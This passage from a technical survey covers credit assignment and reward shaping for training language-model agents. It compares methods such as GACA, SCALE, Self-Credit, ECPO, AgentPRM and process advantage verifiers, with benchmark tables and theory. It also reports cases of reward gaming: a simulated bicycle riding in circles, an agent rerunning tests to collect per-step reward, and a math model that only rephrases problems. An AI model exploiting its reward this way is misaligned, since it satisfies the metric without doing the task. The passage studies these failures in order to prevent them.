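The number c measures how improbable the turn's text was under the policy, relative to the average turn of the attempt. For an average turn, c = 1 and the local comparison supplies three-quarters of the credit. When c is 2 or more, the local comparison supplies all the credit. The idea is that improbable text tends to appear where the policy had a real choice between actions, and that such turns need their own credit.

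*From Outcomes to Steps* (Liu, Kai and colleagues, 2026) kept PPO and its critic but gave the critic a second output, the probability that the attempt will succeed. The method, SCALE, credits each turn with the change in that probability, plus a share of the changes that follow. SCALE gives this credit little weight while the predictions are hardly better than always guessing the current success rate.

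*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studies search agents whose histories outgrow the prompt. When the prompt fills up, the agent replaces it with a summary and cites the turns that supplied important evidence. In a successful attempt, the cited turns get extra credit. A cited turn gets still more if at least two successful attempts cite a matching turn and no failed attempt does. A turn can get an extra penalty if at least two failed attempts cite it and no successful attempt does.

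The table compares the three methods with GRPO. The scores are percentages of tasks solved, averaged over four tries per task for the two tool-use benchmarks.

| Method | Task | Models | GRPO | Finer credit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GACA | ALFWorld | Qwen2.5 1.5B / 7B | 72.8 / 77.6 | 96.9 / 98.2 | 24.1 / 20.6 |
| GACA | WebShop | Qwen2.5 1.5B / 7B | 56.8 / 66.1 | 81.0 / 83.6 | 24.2 / 17.5 |
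| SCALE | ALFWorld | Qwen2.5 1.5B / 7B | 72.8 / 77.6 | 93.4 / 97.4 | 20.6 / 19.8 |
| SCALE | WebShop | Qwen2.5 1.5B / 7B | 56.8 / 66.1 | 78.1 / 83.8 | 21.3 / 17.7 |
| SCALE | ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | Qwen2.5 1.5B / 7B | 21.1 / 49.1 | 46.8 / 66.5 | 25.7 / 17.4 |
| SCALE | BFCL-v4 (calling functions) | Qwen2.5 7B / Qwen3 8B | 37.5 / 37.8 | 44.3 / 51.8 | 6.8 / 14.0 |
| SCALE | AppWorld (phone apps) | Qwen2.5 7B / Qwen3 8B | 30.7 / 31.7 | 42.9 / 49.1 | 12.2 / 17.4 |
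| Self-Credit | BrowseComp-Plus (document search) | Qwen3 8B / 32B | 27.7 / 33.3 | 40.6 / 47.0 | 12.9 / 13.7 |
| Self-Credit | GAIA / xBench-DeepSearch (web research) | Gemma4-E4B | 34.3 / 11.3 | 39.2 / 16.7 | 4.9 / 5.4 |

The gains of up to 4.1 points that Liu and colleagues advertise are leads over the strongest rival method, not over GRPO.

The largest gains in the table shrink under a closer comparison. The GRPO scores beside GACA come from Feng and colleagues' experiments, which ran for 150 training updates. The small GACA model trained on ALFWorld for 300 updates, and its score is the best from evaluations during training. In the GACA experiments, the same software with whole-attempt credit only scored 85.9 percent under the same selection rule. Against that baseline, GACA's gain is 10.9 points, less than half of the 24.1 in the table.

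Liu and colleagues' GRPO scores on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld match those in an earlier paper to the last decimal, which suggests that they copied the scores. Their tests of SCALE's components are more informative. On BFCL-v4 and AppWorld with Qwen3 8B, dropping the success credit but still training the critic to predict success lowered the scores by 5.5 and 5.2 points. As described, SCALE without the success output should be little more than PPO, yet it scored 43.3 and 39.9 percent, compared with 36.3 and 26.7 for PPO. Something else in the setup may account for part of SCALE's lead.

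Self-Credit's closest comparison is SUPO, a method that also summarizes the history but gives every turn the same credit. On BrowseComp-Plus, Self-Credit scores higher than SUPO by 8.5 points with the 8B model and 10.1 points with the 32B model. The test set has 83 questions, so 8.5 points is about seven questions.

In these closer comparisons, finer credit raises scores by roughly 5 to 11 points. That is a useful gain, but the evidence for it is thin. For example, the spread in GACA's ALFWorld scores comes from evaluating one trained model three times, so it does not show how much scores would vary between training runs.

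### How narrow the tests are

Most of these results come from small simulated worlds. ALFWorld has six kinds of household task and stops an attempt after 50 steps. In a sample of 128 attempts there, GACA's trained 1.5B model averaged about ten steps. WebShop stops an attempt after 15 steps. Self-Credit's BrowseComp-Plus attempts were longer, averaging 38 or 39 turns, but the agent searched a fixed collection of documents. None of the three papers tested an agent on repairing a software project, where attempts can average 64 turns.

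ALFWorld also favors methods that compare attempts at the same state. In the GACA sample, 96 percent of steps had an observation that occurred elsewhere in the group. The benchmark also leaves little room for improvement. The 7B model scored 98.2 percent on GACA's 128 evaluation tasks, which means it failed two or three of them.

Some evidence suggests that finer credit matters more as tasks lengthen. In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) credit an agent for each milestone it reaches, such as picking up the right object. With a 1.5B model on ALFWorld, their method, BEACON, succeeded on 96.8 percent of short tasks and GRPO on 76.7 percent. On long tasks, BEACON succeeded on 92.9 percent and GRPO on 53.5 percent. But "long" here means the best solution takes more than seven steps. BEACON also needs a program that recognizes milestones,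 which gives it information GRPO doesn't get.

### When finer credit does harm

A comparison at one state uses only the attempts that reached it, so luck can dominate. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou et al., 2026) describes an ALFWorld state that eight attempts visited. Seven took action A, and six of those succeeded. The other took action B and succeeded. The average result is 7/8 = 0.875, so without discounting or division by a standard deviation, GiGPO's local term gives B a credit of 1 − 0.875 = +0.125. The seven attempts with A receive an average credit of 6/7 − 7/8 ≈ −0.018. Training therefore pushes the policy toward B, which was tried only once, and away from A, which worked six times out of seven.

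This gets more common as the agent improves, because a good policy mostly repeats one action and only occasionally tries others. Li and colleagues found that the share of states where at least one action appeared more than once rose from 9 to 28 percent during training. In these states, one action may be well sampled while another has been tried only once.

Their remedy, ECPO, has two parts. It pulls each action's average toward the average of the state, and pulls harder when the action has few samples:

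μ̃(a) = [ n(a) · Ḡ(a) + κ · μ ] / [ n(a) + κ ]

Here n(a) is the number of attempts that took the action, Ḡ(a) is their average result, μ is the average result at the state, and κ sets the strength of the pull. ECPO then multiplies the local credit by the share of the variation in results that the choice of action explains, much as *AdaStep* does, and reduces it further for small groups.

In the example, nearly all of the reduction in B's credit comes from the second part. With κ = 2, B's estimate falls from 1 to 0.92 and A's rises from 0.857 to 0.861, so B still ranks higher, as it would for any κ. ECPO then divides by the spread between the actions' estimates, which has also shrunk, so B's credit falls only from 1.40 to 1.34. But the choice of action explains only 2 percent of the variation at this state, so the final multiplication reduces B's credit to less than 0.03. With the 1.5B model,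 ECPO beat GiGPO by 5.2 points on ALFWorld and 7.3 on WebShop. With the 7B model, the gains were 1.1 and 2.3 points.

In one example from the BEACON paper, GiGPO's local comparison gives a milestone the lowest credit of all. The agent completed two milestones and then failed the task. GRPO gave every action −2.50. GiGPO gave the first milestone −4.00 because it compared this attempt's failure with the successes of other attempts that had passed through the same state. In a successful attempt with a needless detour, GiGPO gave the detour +8.10, more than any other action. BEACON gave the milestone +0.51 and the detour −1.10. Wang and colleagues picked these two attempts as illustrations. Such errors can cancel over many attempts, but a training group contains only a handful.

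Milestones can also be misleading. When Wang and colleagues removed the whole-attempt part of BEACON's credit, success on ALFWorld fell from 91.4 to 23.4 percent, far below GRPO's 72.8. They explain that an action can reach the next milestone but still cause the attempt to fail later, which only the final result reveals. On WebShop, where reaching milestones is more closely tied to finishing the task, the same change lowered performance by only 7.7 points.

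Both kinds of credit are thus estimates of the same advantage, with different errors, and this is the case for mixing them. The GACA paper derives the weight on the local estimate that makes the expected squared error smallest:

λ* = (M₁ − χ) / (M₁ + M₂ − 2χ)

M₁ is the mean squared error of the whole-attempt credit, M₂ is the mean squared error of the local credit, and χ is the average product of the two errors. If the errors are unrelated, χ is 0. A local estimate with three times the squared error of the whole-attempt estimate then still gets a weight of 1/4, because their errors partly offset each other. In the 1.5B experiments on ALFWorld, whole-attempt credit alone solved 85.9 percent of tasks and local credit alone solved 84.6 percent. The best fixed mixture solved 93.1 percent, and the mixture with varying weights solved 96.9 percent. Most of the gain therefore came from combining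 the two kinds of credit, and varying the weights added about five tasks out of 128.

SCALE shows the same pattern within a critic. Liu and colleagues credited each turn with only the change in predicted success over that turn, so the credit relied entirely on the critic's predictions. The scores were 39.8 percent on BFCL-v4 and 31.1 percent on AppWorld, worse than the 46.3 and 44.0 percent they got with no success credit.

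Outside the small worlds, training with GiGPO can leave a model worse than it was before. Yin and colleagues found that Gemma4-E4B scored 23.4 percent on GAIA before training, 34.3 percent after GRPO and 13.3 percent after GiGPO. Their own method, Self-Credit, is fragile too. Without the penalty for turns that only failed attempts cite, the 8B model scored 26.5 percent on BrowseComp-Plus, below the 32.1 percent from SUPO, which credits all turns equally. The model had learned to keep searching and never commit to an answer. Self-Credit also assumes that turns contribute independently to the outcome, which Minsky thought would be true only in special cases.

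### How much can final results teach?

GACA, SCALE and Self-Credit receive no scores for individual steps. They rework the same final results that GRPO uses, and *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) offers a theoretical reason why those results could be enough. The paper compares a set of recorded attempts that includes the true reward for every step (process supervision) with one that includes only the total reward for each attempt (outcome supervision). Many people believe that learning from totals takes far more data.

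Their proof starts from a simple procedure. Choose, from a set 𝓡 of candidate reward models, the r̂ whose step rewards come closest to adding up to the recorded totals. SPA-RL fits its progress scores in the same way. Theorem 1 then says that with probability at least 1 − δ, for every policy π:

| J_r̂(π) − J(π) | ≲ H^(3/2) · √( C(π) · log(|𝓡|/δ) / n )

J(π) is the true expected total of policy π, and J_r̂(π) is the total the fitted model predicts for it. H is the number of steps in an attempt, n is the number of recorded attempts, and ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor".

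C(π) measures data coverage as the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between how often π takes an action in a state and how often the policy that produced the data did so. Suppose each turn offers two commands, both lead to the same next state, and the data policy picks each half the time. A policy that always picks the first command does so twice as often as the data policy, so C = 2 regardless of the number of turns. A cruder analysis would compare whole trajectories. The new policy produces its one trajectory 2⁶ = 64 times as often as the data policy over six turns, and about 18 billion billion times as often over 64 turns. Researchers had thought that outcome supervision depended on this trajectory ratio, which grows exponentially with the number of turns. Theorem 1 shows that it can depend on C(π) instead, as process supervision does.

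Shared states make this possible. Suppose two attempts pass through the same state, and the data also contain the two attempts made by swapping their second halves. If the fitted rewards add up to the correct total for all four, any error in the first halves must be the same in both, and the second halves must cancel it exactly. Individual step rewards may be wrong, but the predicted total is right for any policy that recombines these halves. The theorem is therefore about predicting how well a policy will do, and doesn't guarantee correct credit for any step.

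"No harder up to polynomial factors in the horizon" means that the extra data needed grows like a power of H, such as H³, and not like 2ᴴ. The increase can still be large, because n must grow with the cube of H to keep the error bound fixed, so going from 6 turns to 64 multiplies n by about 1,200. This is an upper limit, and the real requirement may be much lower.

The theorem leaves much open for language-model agents. If the state is the full transcript, two attempts that have differed once never share a state again. The last state then contains the whole trajectory, so the two coverage numbers are equal. Process supervision would have the same coverage number, so the theorem's comparison still holds, but neither kind of supervision would have the small C that makes the result attractive.

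The meaning of "process supervision" matters as well. In the bug example, the true step rewards are five zeros and the verdict, which tell a learner nothing that the verdict alone doesn't. A programmer who marks the wrong file as a mistake supplies something closer to an advantage, and Theorem 1 does not say how many attempts such marks would save. (Jia and colleagues treat advantages in a separate result.)

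Finally, the procedure learns from a fixed set of attempts, assumes that the true reward model is among the candidates, and finds the best fit exactly. To guarantee a good policy afterward, the basic version also needs data that cover every policy the training might return. GRPO collects new attempts as it goes and gives every turn the same credit, so the theorem doesn't establish that GRPO learns efficiently. Jia and colleagues suggest that any gap in practice probably comes from the algorithms. The gains of GACA, SCALE and Self-Credit fit that view, since all three learned more from final results without new labels.

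### When credit can be known at all

Zhang asks a different question, which is whether a given kind of evidence could reveal a step's credit even if there were an unlimited amount of it. The survey defines the credit of an action a as a difference:

Δ = E[ R(a, then continue) − R(a′, then continue) ]

Here a′ is the alternative chosen for comparison. According to Zhang's Proposition 1, the average difference between paired branches is an unbiased estimate of Δ if both branches in each pair start from the same restored state and continue under the same rules. Using the same random seeds in both branches can reduce the noise without changing what the comparison measures. Zhang also recommends running identical branches more than once, because the differences between them show how large an apparent effect could be when the action hasn't changed.

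Zhang uses an abstract example of two worlds to show that a text log can leave even the sign of Δ open. A bug-fixing agent can make the example concrete. Suppose a project's cache is out of date half the time. A screenshot shows the agent whether the cache is out of date, but the log keeps only text. The agent clears the cache when it is out of date and leaves it alone otherwise, and every attempt succeeds. The log then contains identical histories, two different actions and a reward of 1 every time.

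| Cache | Action taken | Reward | Other action, world 1 | Other action, world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| out of date | clears it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| up to date | leaves it | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In world 1, clearing the cache always works, and leaving it alone works only when the cache is up to date. The average result is 1 for clearing and 0.5 for leaving, so the effect of clearing is +0.5. In world 2, an old cache does no harm, but clearing an up-to-date one breaks the build. The average result is now 0.5 for clearing and 1 for leaving, so the effect is −0.5. Both worlds produce the same log, so no method that uses only the log can tell them apart.

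Saving the screenshot would explain the agent's choices, but the log would still contain no attempt in which the agent left an old cache alone. To get one, someone has to restore a project with an old cache and make the agent leave the cache alone. A result of 0 means world 1, and a result of 1 means world 2.

Zhang sorts claims about credit into four levels by the evidence behind them: restored states with a changed action, logs that meet the conditions for a causal comparison, a model's simulation of the alternative, and predictions or other proxies. A method at the lowest level, such as a critic, can still train a good agent. The survey proposes a standard form, the CA-ID Card, on which researchers would state the unit they credit, the alternative action, how they restored the state and what result would refute their claim. It also audits the reporting in 42 papers, including whether methods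 had equal computing budgets and whether the papers gave uncertainty and replay details. Zhang does not turn the audit into a ranking because the experiments are too different.

A few researchers have checked credit directly. Liu and colleagues tried several actions from the same point in ALFWorld and WebShop attempts, and continued the attempt several times after each action. They measured how often an ordinary PPO critic ranked pairs of actions in the same order as the results of these continuations. The critic was less accurate for earlier decisions, and close to chance for the earliest. Yin and colleagues used BrowseComp-Plus, which records which documents hold the evidence, to compare the turns the agent cited with the searches that found such a document. They scored the citations by F1, which penalizes both missed turns and wrongly cited ones. The 32B agent scored 59.7 percent, compared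 with 32.8 for random citations. This check doesn't rely on the agent's own judgment, though finding a useful document doesn't necessarily change the outcome.

GACA gives more local credit to turns with improbable text, on the theory that the choice of action matters more there. For its most direct test of that theory, GACA restored the states at two turns from one attempt at each of 32 tasks, sampled eight actions at each state and continued from every action twice. The policy varied its actions more at the turns with improbable text, but the results varied less between actions there, by 0.08 (95 percent interval −0.36 to +0.20), so the test could not show that the choice mattered more. The test was weak because all eight samples were the same action at 47 of the 64 states. Still, shuffling the weights among the turns of an attempt had cut success from 96.9 to 88.5 percent, so where GACA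 puts its local credit seems to matter, though the reason is unconfirmed.

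## Is a measure of progress the same thing as a value function?

Engineers can reward an agent for progress while it works, instead of dividing up a final result afterward. This is called reward shaping. But rewards for apparent progress can teach the wrong behavior. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the program for driving toward the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point, because it was rewarded on the part of each circle that headed toward the goal and not punished on the rest.

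Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their account and explains the failure with an example in which an agent moves along a short row of positions. Every move costs 1, and reaching the goal pays 100. Suppose someone adds a bonus of 3 for each move toward the goal. A move forward now earns +2 and a move back still costs 1, so each round trip earns +1. An agent with unlimited time can collect more by moving back and forth than by reaching the goal. In a similar example from Brown University lecture slides (2024), a soccer robot rewarded for reaching the ball can earn more by touching it repeatedly than by scoring goals.

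Klassen's slides present a 1999 paper of the same name by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, who found a general remedy. In the row of positions, this means subtracting 3 from the reward for every move away from the goal. The trip forward and back then has a total reward of −2, the same as before the bonus.

### Paying for changes in a potential

Ng, Harada and Russell give every state s a score Φ(s), its potential. When an action takes the agent from s to s′, the agent receives the true reward plus a shaping reward:

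F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. Over a whole attempt of T steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to:

Σₜ γᵗ [ γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) ] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

When the rewards for changes in potential are added up, each intermediate state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves. Only the first and last potentials remain, so an agent that returns to its starting state gets no net reward from these changes.

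The last potential can favor one action over another, unlike the first, which is the same whatever the agent does. Suppose the potential is 2 when an attempt ends with a report and 0 when the agent runs out of turns. Without discounting, writing a report then adds 2 to the agent's total reward, which is twice the verifier's reward for a working repair. Engineers avoid this by setting the potential to zero wherever an attempt can end.

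With that condition, shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. The proof starts from the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of an action under the best policy as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action that follows:

Q\*(s,a) = E[ r + γ max Q\*(s′,a′) ]

Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and both adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives:

Q\*(s,a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max ( Q\*(s′,a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

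This is the Bellman equation for the task with shaped rewards, with Q\* − Φ in place of Q\*. Shaping therefore subtracts Φ(s) from the value of every action in state s, so the actions keep their order. Klassen notes that the same subtraction holds for any policy, so shaping also preserves nearly optimal policies.

According to the Brown University slides, every shaping reward of another form fails in at least one environment. In a particular task, other changes can also be harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterizes all the changes that preserve the optimal policies.

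The theorem allows any potential, even a useless one. A bad potential can slow learning by sending the agent exploring in the wrong places, but it does not change which policy is best. The ideal potential is V\*, the value function of the best policy. In a deterministic environment, the shaped reward for an action is then r + γV\*(s′) − V\*(s), which equals the action's advantage under the best policy. This is zero for a best action and negative for any other, so an agent could act perfectly by choosing the action with the highest immediate shaped reward.

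V\* is unknown before training, but a rough estimate of it can still help. In one of Klassen's examples, an agent crosses a grid, and each attempted move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. Moving toward the goal makes roughly 0.8 squares of progress per step. With 8 squares to go, a reasonable potential is −8/0.8 = −10, the negative of the expected number of steps. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) doesn't require such task knowledge. It uses the agent's current estimate of the value function as the potential, so the potential improves as the agent learns.

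### What happens when the true reward is missing

Suppose a fairly weak policy attempts the bug repair and succeeds 30 percent of the time. It sometimes edits code before reading the error message, so reading the message helps. It also spoils one working repair in ten with a last-minute change. Rerunning the tests does not reduce that risk, but finishing without another edit removes it. The chance of success starts at 0.30 and then changes as follows:

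| Turn | Action | Chance before | Chance after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads the error | 0.30 | 0.35 | +0.05 |
| 2 | opens the wrong file | 0.35 | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| 3 | finds the faulty function | 0.30 | 0.70 | +0.40 |
| 4 | edits the function | 0.70 | 0.90 | +0.20 |
| 5 | reruns the tests | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 6 | writes the report and finishes | 0.90 | 1.0 | +0.10 |

The changes add up to 0.70, the outcome of 1 minus the starting value of 0.30.

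The agent would also receive these rewards if engineers used this policy's value function as the potential and added each change in potential to the true reward. At turn 6, the potential falls from 0.90 to the required final value of zero and the verifier gives a reward of 1, so the agent receives +0.10. If the verifier had rejected the repair, the agent would have received −0.90 at turn 6 and −0.30 over the whole attempt.

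Now suppose engineers drop the verifier's reward and keep only the potential. Every attempt earns −0.30, whether it succeeds or fails, so training has no signal to learn from. They can fix this by setting the final potential to the verifier's verdict, 1 or 0. The changes in potential then reproduce the table on their own, but only because the verifier supplied the final value. If a trained model supplies it instead, the total becomes the model's score for the final state minus a constant, and training favors whatever final states the model scores highly, even if those scores are wrong. The guarantee that a bad potential does no lasting harm applies only when the true reward stays in the sum.

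Shaping also helps credit assignment less than a reader might expect from the table. GRPO compares whole attempts, and shaping lowers the total reward of every attempt at the task by the same 0.30. Subtracting the group average removes that constant, so each attempt gets the same credit as before. An algorithm that credits a turn with all the rewards from that turn onward would give the wrong-file turn 1 − 0.35 = +0.65, so the potential acts only as a baseline. To give that turn −0.05, the algorithm has to credit each turn with its own reward and largely ignore later ones, as generalized advantage estimation does with a low λ.

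Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for algorithms that learn action values directly, shaping with a potential produces the same updates as adding that potential to the initial action values instead. In this sense, a potential is a first guess about value, which experience then corrects.

### Why action values make poor step rewards

An agent rewarded for each turn's action value, which is the chance of success after that turn, can collect reward without making progress. The six turns would receive 0.35, 0.30, 0.70, 0.90, 0.90 and 1.0, for a total of 4.15. Each needless rerun of the tests would add another 0.90, whereas it would add nothing if the reward were the change in the chance of success. An agent that reran the tests ten more times and then spoiled the repair would receive 12.15, nearly three times as much as the agent that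 fixes the bug and stops.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, saw this kind of failure in mathematics. They rewarded each step of a solution according to the chance that a strong second model would solve the problem from there. That chance stays high after a step that only restates the question, so the step gets a large reward without making progress. The trained model only rephrased the question and did not solve it.

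Action values are still a common choice. Math-Shepherd, an automatic labeling method from 2024, takes a partial mathematical solution, samples several continuations and scores the latest step by how they end. Setlur and colleagues and Jia and colleagues both class its labels as action values. Such labels do no harm when an algorithm only compares actions available in the same state, because Q and the advantage differ there by V(s), which is the same for every action, so they rank the actions identically. They cause problems when an algorithm adds them up over an attempt or compares steps taken from different states.

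Beam search extends several partial solutions, scores the new steps and keeps only the best few, so it compares steps taken from different states. Setlur and colleagues give an example in which one step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 but starts from a promising partial solution, while another raises it by 0.20 from a less promising one. Ranking by action value keeps the step that lowered the chance of success and drops the one that raised it. If the values are exact, the step it keeps does have the better chance of success when the current policy continues alone. The argument for counting progress here is that it helps exploration. A search that keeps only high-value states can fill up with variations on one approach and may abandon another just as it starts to work.

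### Why any policy's advantage works

Jia and colleagues, whose Theorem 1 concerned learning from totals, also asked what happens when step scores replace the true reward completely. They take any policy μ, good or bad, and reward each action by its advantage under μ. For every policy π, the expected total is then:

J_A(π) = J(π) − J(μ)

Kakade and Langford published the performance difference identity, J(π) = J(μ) + J_A(π), in 2002. Here J(π) is the true expected outcome of policy π, and J_A(π) is its expected total reward when the rewards are the advantages of policy μ. J(μ) does not depend on π, so the policy that earns the most of this reward also has the best true outcome.

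The identity follows from the same cancelling sum as before. In a deterministic environment without discounting, an action's advantage under μ is r + V(s′) − V(s), where V is μ's value function. The advantages over an attempt sum to the true total reward minus V(s₀), which is μ's expected outcome from the start. Chance in the environment changes the sum for a single attempt but not the average. If μ is the weak bug-fixing policy, the summed advantage per attempt is 0.70 for an agent that always succeeds and −0.30 for one that always fails.

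The true reward is therefore still needed. Advantages under μ depend on how often μ succeeds, and measuring that requires the verifier. Jia and colleagues assume access to a verifier or to continuations with known outcomes.

Their counterexample for action values has two steps. An agent first enters a left or right room, for no reward, and then chooses one of two actions. The rewards for these actions are 1 and 0 in the left room, and 2/3 and 1/2 in the right room. The policy μ goes left and takes the worse action in either room, so its value is 0 in the left room and 1/2 in the right. The table adds up the rewards for an agent that takes the better action in each room.

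| Route | True reward | Action values under μ | Advantages under μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| left room | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| right room | 0 + 2/3 = 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

With action values as rewards, the agent learns to go right and loses a third of a point. It receives 1/2 for entering a promising room and then the full 2/3 for its action there, so the room's value is counted twice. The advantage for the last action subtracts the 1/2 already received. Because J(μ) is 0 here, the advantages add up to exactly the true reward.

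This proves that action values can mislead a learner, but not how often they do so in practice. The positive result has limits as well. Theorem 6 covers learned rewards that only approximate the advantage. If the approximation has a root-mean-square error of ε, and training comes within ε′ of the best policy for the learned reward, then the policy's true outcome falls short of the best possible one by at most:

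2H√C · ε + ε′

As in Theorem 1, H is the number of steps and C measures data coverage, here for every possible policy. The paper defines ε as the mean squared error, but the proof needs the square root of that error. With C = 2 and ε = 0.01, the first term is about 0.17 for six turns and 1.8 for 64 turns. Outcomes lie between 0 and 1, so the bound guarantees nothing for the 64-turn task.

The theorem also covers only which policy is best, not how quickly training will find it. Suppose μ is so weak that it never completes a repair, however much of the work the agent has already done. Its value then stays at 0 throughout the attempt, so all of the reward arrives with the final verdict, as it would without step rewards.

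### Whose progress?

Setlur and colleagues therefore separate the policy in training, which they call the base policy π, from the policy that measures progress, the prover μ. They credit each step with:

Q^π(s,a) + α · A^μ(s,a)

The left term is the base policy's expected outcome after the step. The right term is the change in the prover's chance of success, weighted by α. Using the base policy as its own prover would only make the update larger, because the policy gradient already weights actions by their advantage under π.

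The formula credits a step with the prover's advantage for that step alone. If it also included the prover's advantages for all later steps, they would mostly cancel and leave a baseline, as in potential-based shaping. Counting only the current step lets the prover influence the result of training, but removes the guarantee that the best policy stays the same. For example, a prover might make good use of a debugging tool that the base policy cannot operate. The prover's advantages would then push the base policy to open the tool, which helps only if the base policy later learns to use it.

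Setlur and colleagues derive two conditions for a useful prover. Its advantages must vary across the actions the base policy takes, since otherwise they don't distinguish those actions. They must also not conflict too strongly with the base policy's own advantages. In an idealized setting with exact values, the guaranteed improvement from one update is larger when the prover's advantages vary more and conflict less.

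A prover's chance of success hardly changes from one step to the next if it is so weak that it fails from every state or so strong that it succeeds from every state. The effect is easy to calculate for a best-of-K prover, which makes K attempts from a state and keeps the best one. If the base policy succeeds with probability Q and the prover can recognize a correct answer, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − Q)^K. The table shows how much credit such provers would give to two steps, one on a very hard problem and the other in the bug repair.

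| Prover | Base chance rises from 0.02 to 0.05 | Base chance rises from 0.30 to 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| K = 1 (the base policy) | +0.03 | +0.40 |
| K = 4 | +0.11 | +0.23 |
| K = 32 | +0.33 | less than +0.0001 |
| K = 256 | +0.01 | less than +0.0001 |

On the hard problem, a stronger prover makes small differences between steps easier to detect. When Q is small, the prover's chance of success is roughly K times Q, so the differences between steps grow by a factor of about K and their variance by about K². In the bug repair, however, 32 attempts almost always include a success whether or not the agent has found the faulty function, so a prover that strong barely distinguishes the two cases. The right strength therefore depends on how difficult the task is for the current policy, and it changes as the policy improves.

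Setlur and colleagues first tested this on an artificial task in which a policy had to produce a hidden sequence of tokens. With a suitable prover, the policy reached 100 percent accuracy in 350 training iterations, while training on the outcome alone was ineffective. Only provers of intermediate strength helped. The experimenters calculated the values exactly, so estimation errors cannot explain why the weaker and stronger provers failed.

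In the main experiments, they trained process advantage verifiers, or PAVs, to predict the prover's advantages, using continuations from partial solutions. The base policies were Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and the tasks were competition problems from the MATH dataset. At the time, automatically labeled process reward models had beaten outcome reward models by only 1 to 2 percent. According to the paper's abstract, beam search with PAVs was more than 8 percent more accurate than choosing among complete solutions with an outcome reward model, and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient. The body of the paper reports 10 times the compute efficiency for the two smaller models. Reinforcement learning with PAVs improved accuracy by more than 6 percent over training on outcomes and needed a fifth to a sixth as many samples.

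Provers of middling strength worked best there too. With the 2-billion-parameter base policy, a best-of-4 prover guided the search better than best-of-2 or best-of-32. The 27-billion-parameter model benefited more from using the 9-billion-parameter model as prover than from using itself. In reinforcement learning, the smallest model was the best prover for both the 2- and 9-billion-parameter policies, even though the policies soon became stronger than it. So a prover, unlike a teacher in ordinary imitation, does not have to solve problems better than the policy it helps.

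The gains may come from a PAV's ability to credit a good step in a failed solution. After training with PAVs, the 2-billion-parameter model solved over 7 percent more problems when it had several attempts at each, for every number of attempts up to 128. With 64 or more attempts, the model trained on outcomes solved fewer problems than it had before reinforcement learning, perhaps because its solutions had become too similar.

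These results are now mainly of historical interest. They come from one family of small models and one kind of task, in which sampling another continuation only requires generating more text. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 showed that rewards for final answers could train a strong reasoning model without a process reward model. Jia and colleagues proved the theorem about advantages in March, and another group applied the distinction between value and progress to agents in November.

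### Promise and progress in AgentPRM

*AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agent's steps are rarely correct or incorrect the way steps in a proof are, because an agent that clicks the wrong button can often go back. It therefore scores a step by its promise, which is the action value Q, and by its progress, which is the advantage. It measures both under the agent's own policy, without a separate prover.

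Xi and colleagues illustrate why promise is not enough with an agent that has to log in before it can post a comment. Opening the login page takes the agent away from the page where the comment belongs, but is necessary. This is a good argument against measuring progress by how close the agent appears to be to its goal, but a weaker one against Q, because an accurate estimate of the chance of success would already reflect the need to log in.

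AgentPRM uses a single network M that outputs one number for each step, its predicted action value. Training reduces the sum of two errors:

½ [ Mₜ − Q̂ₜ ]² + β [ (Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁) − (Q̂ₜ − Q̂ₜ₋₁) ]²

Q̂ₜ is the training label for step t, and Xi and colleagues set β to 1. The left-hand term is the error in promise, and the right-hand term is the error in progress. Their environments are deterministic and give no reward before the end, so the value of a state equals the action value of the step that led to it. The change from one label to the next can therefore be used as the advantage.

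Suppose the true chance of success is 0.30 before the agent finds the faulty function and 0.70 after. A network that predicts 0.40 and 0.80 is wrong by 0.10 both times but gets the change right, so its progress error is zero. A network that predicts 0.40 and 0.60 is also wrong by 0.10 both times, but it predicts a change of 0.20 instead of 0.40, which halves the credit for the search and gives a progress error of 0.2² = 0.04. The progress term penalizes the mistakes that distort a step's credit. It adds no new information about the task, since subtracting the action values already gives the progress.

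Xi and colleagues used the network mainly to guide beam search. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B when the search keeps eight partial attempts and expands each in eight ways. The process value model labels every step with the result of the attempt it belongs to. WebShop is the simulated shop from earlier experiments. In BabyAI, an agent follows instructions in a grid world, and in TextCraft, it makes items using Minecraft recipes. The BabyAI scores are average rewards, and the others are success rates in percent.

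| Task | Outcome reward model | Process value model | AgentPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 57.0 | 54.5 | 76.0 |
| BabyAI | 83.7 | 89.1 | 89.8 |
| TextCraft | 43.3 | 44.3 | 56.7 |

Each test had only 90 to 100 tasks, so the lead on BabyAI is too small to mean much, while the 12.4 points on TextCraft correspond to about twelve tasks. With the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, AgentPRM led the process value model by 5.0, 2.3 and 6.1 points at the same search size, but it scored below the process value model on BabyAI in the smallest search.

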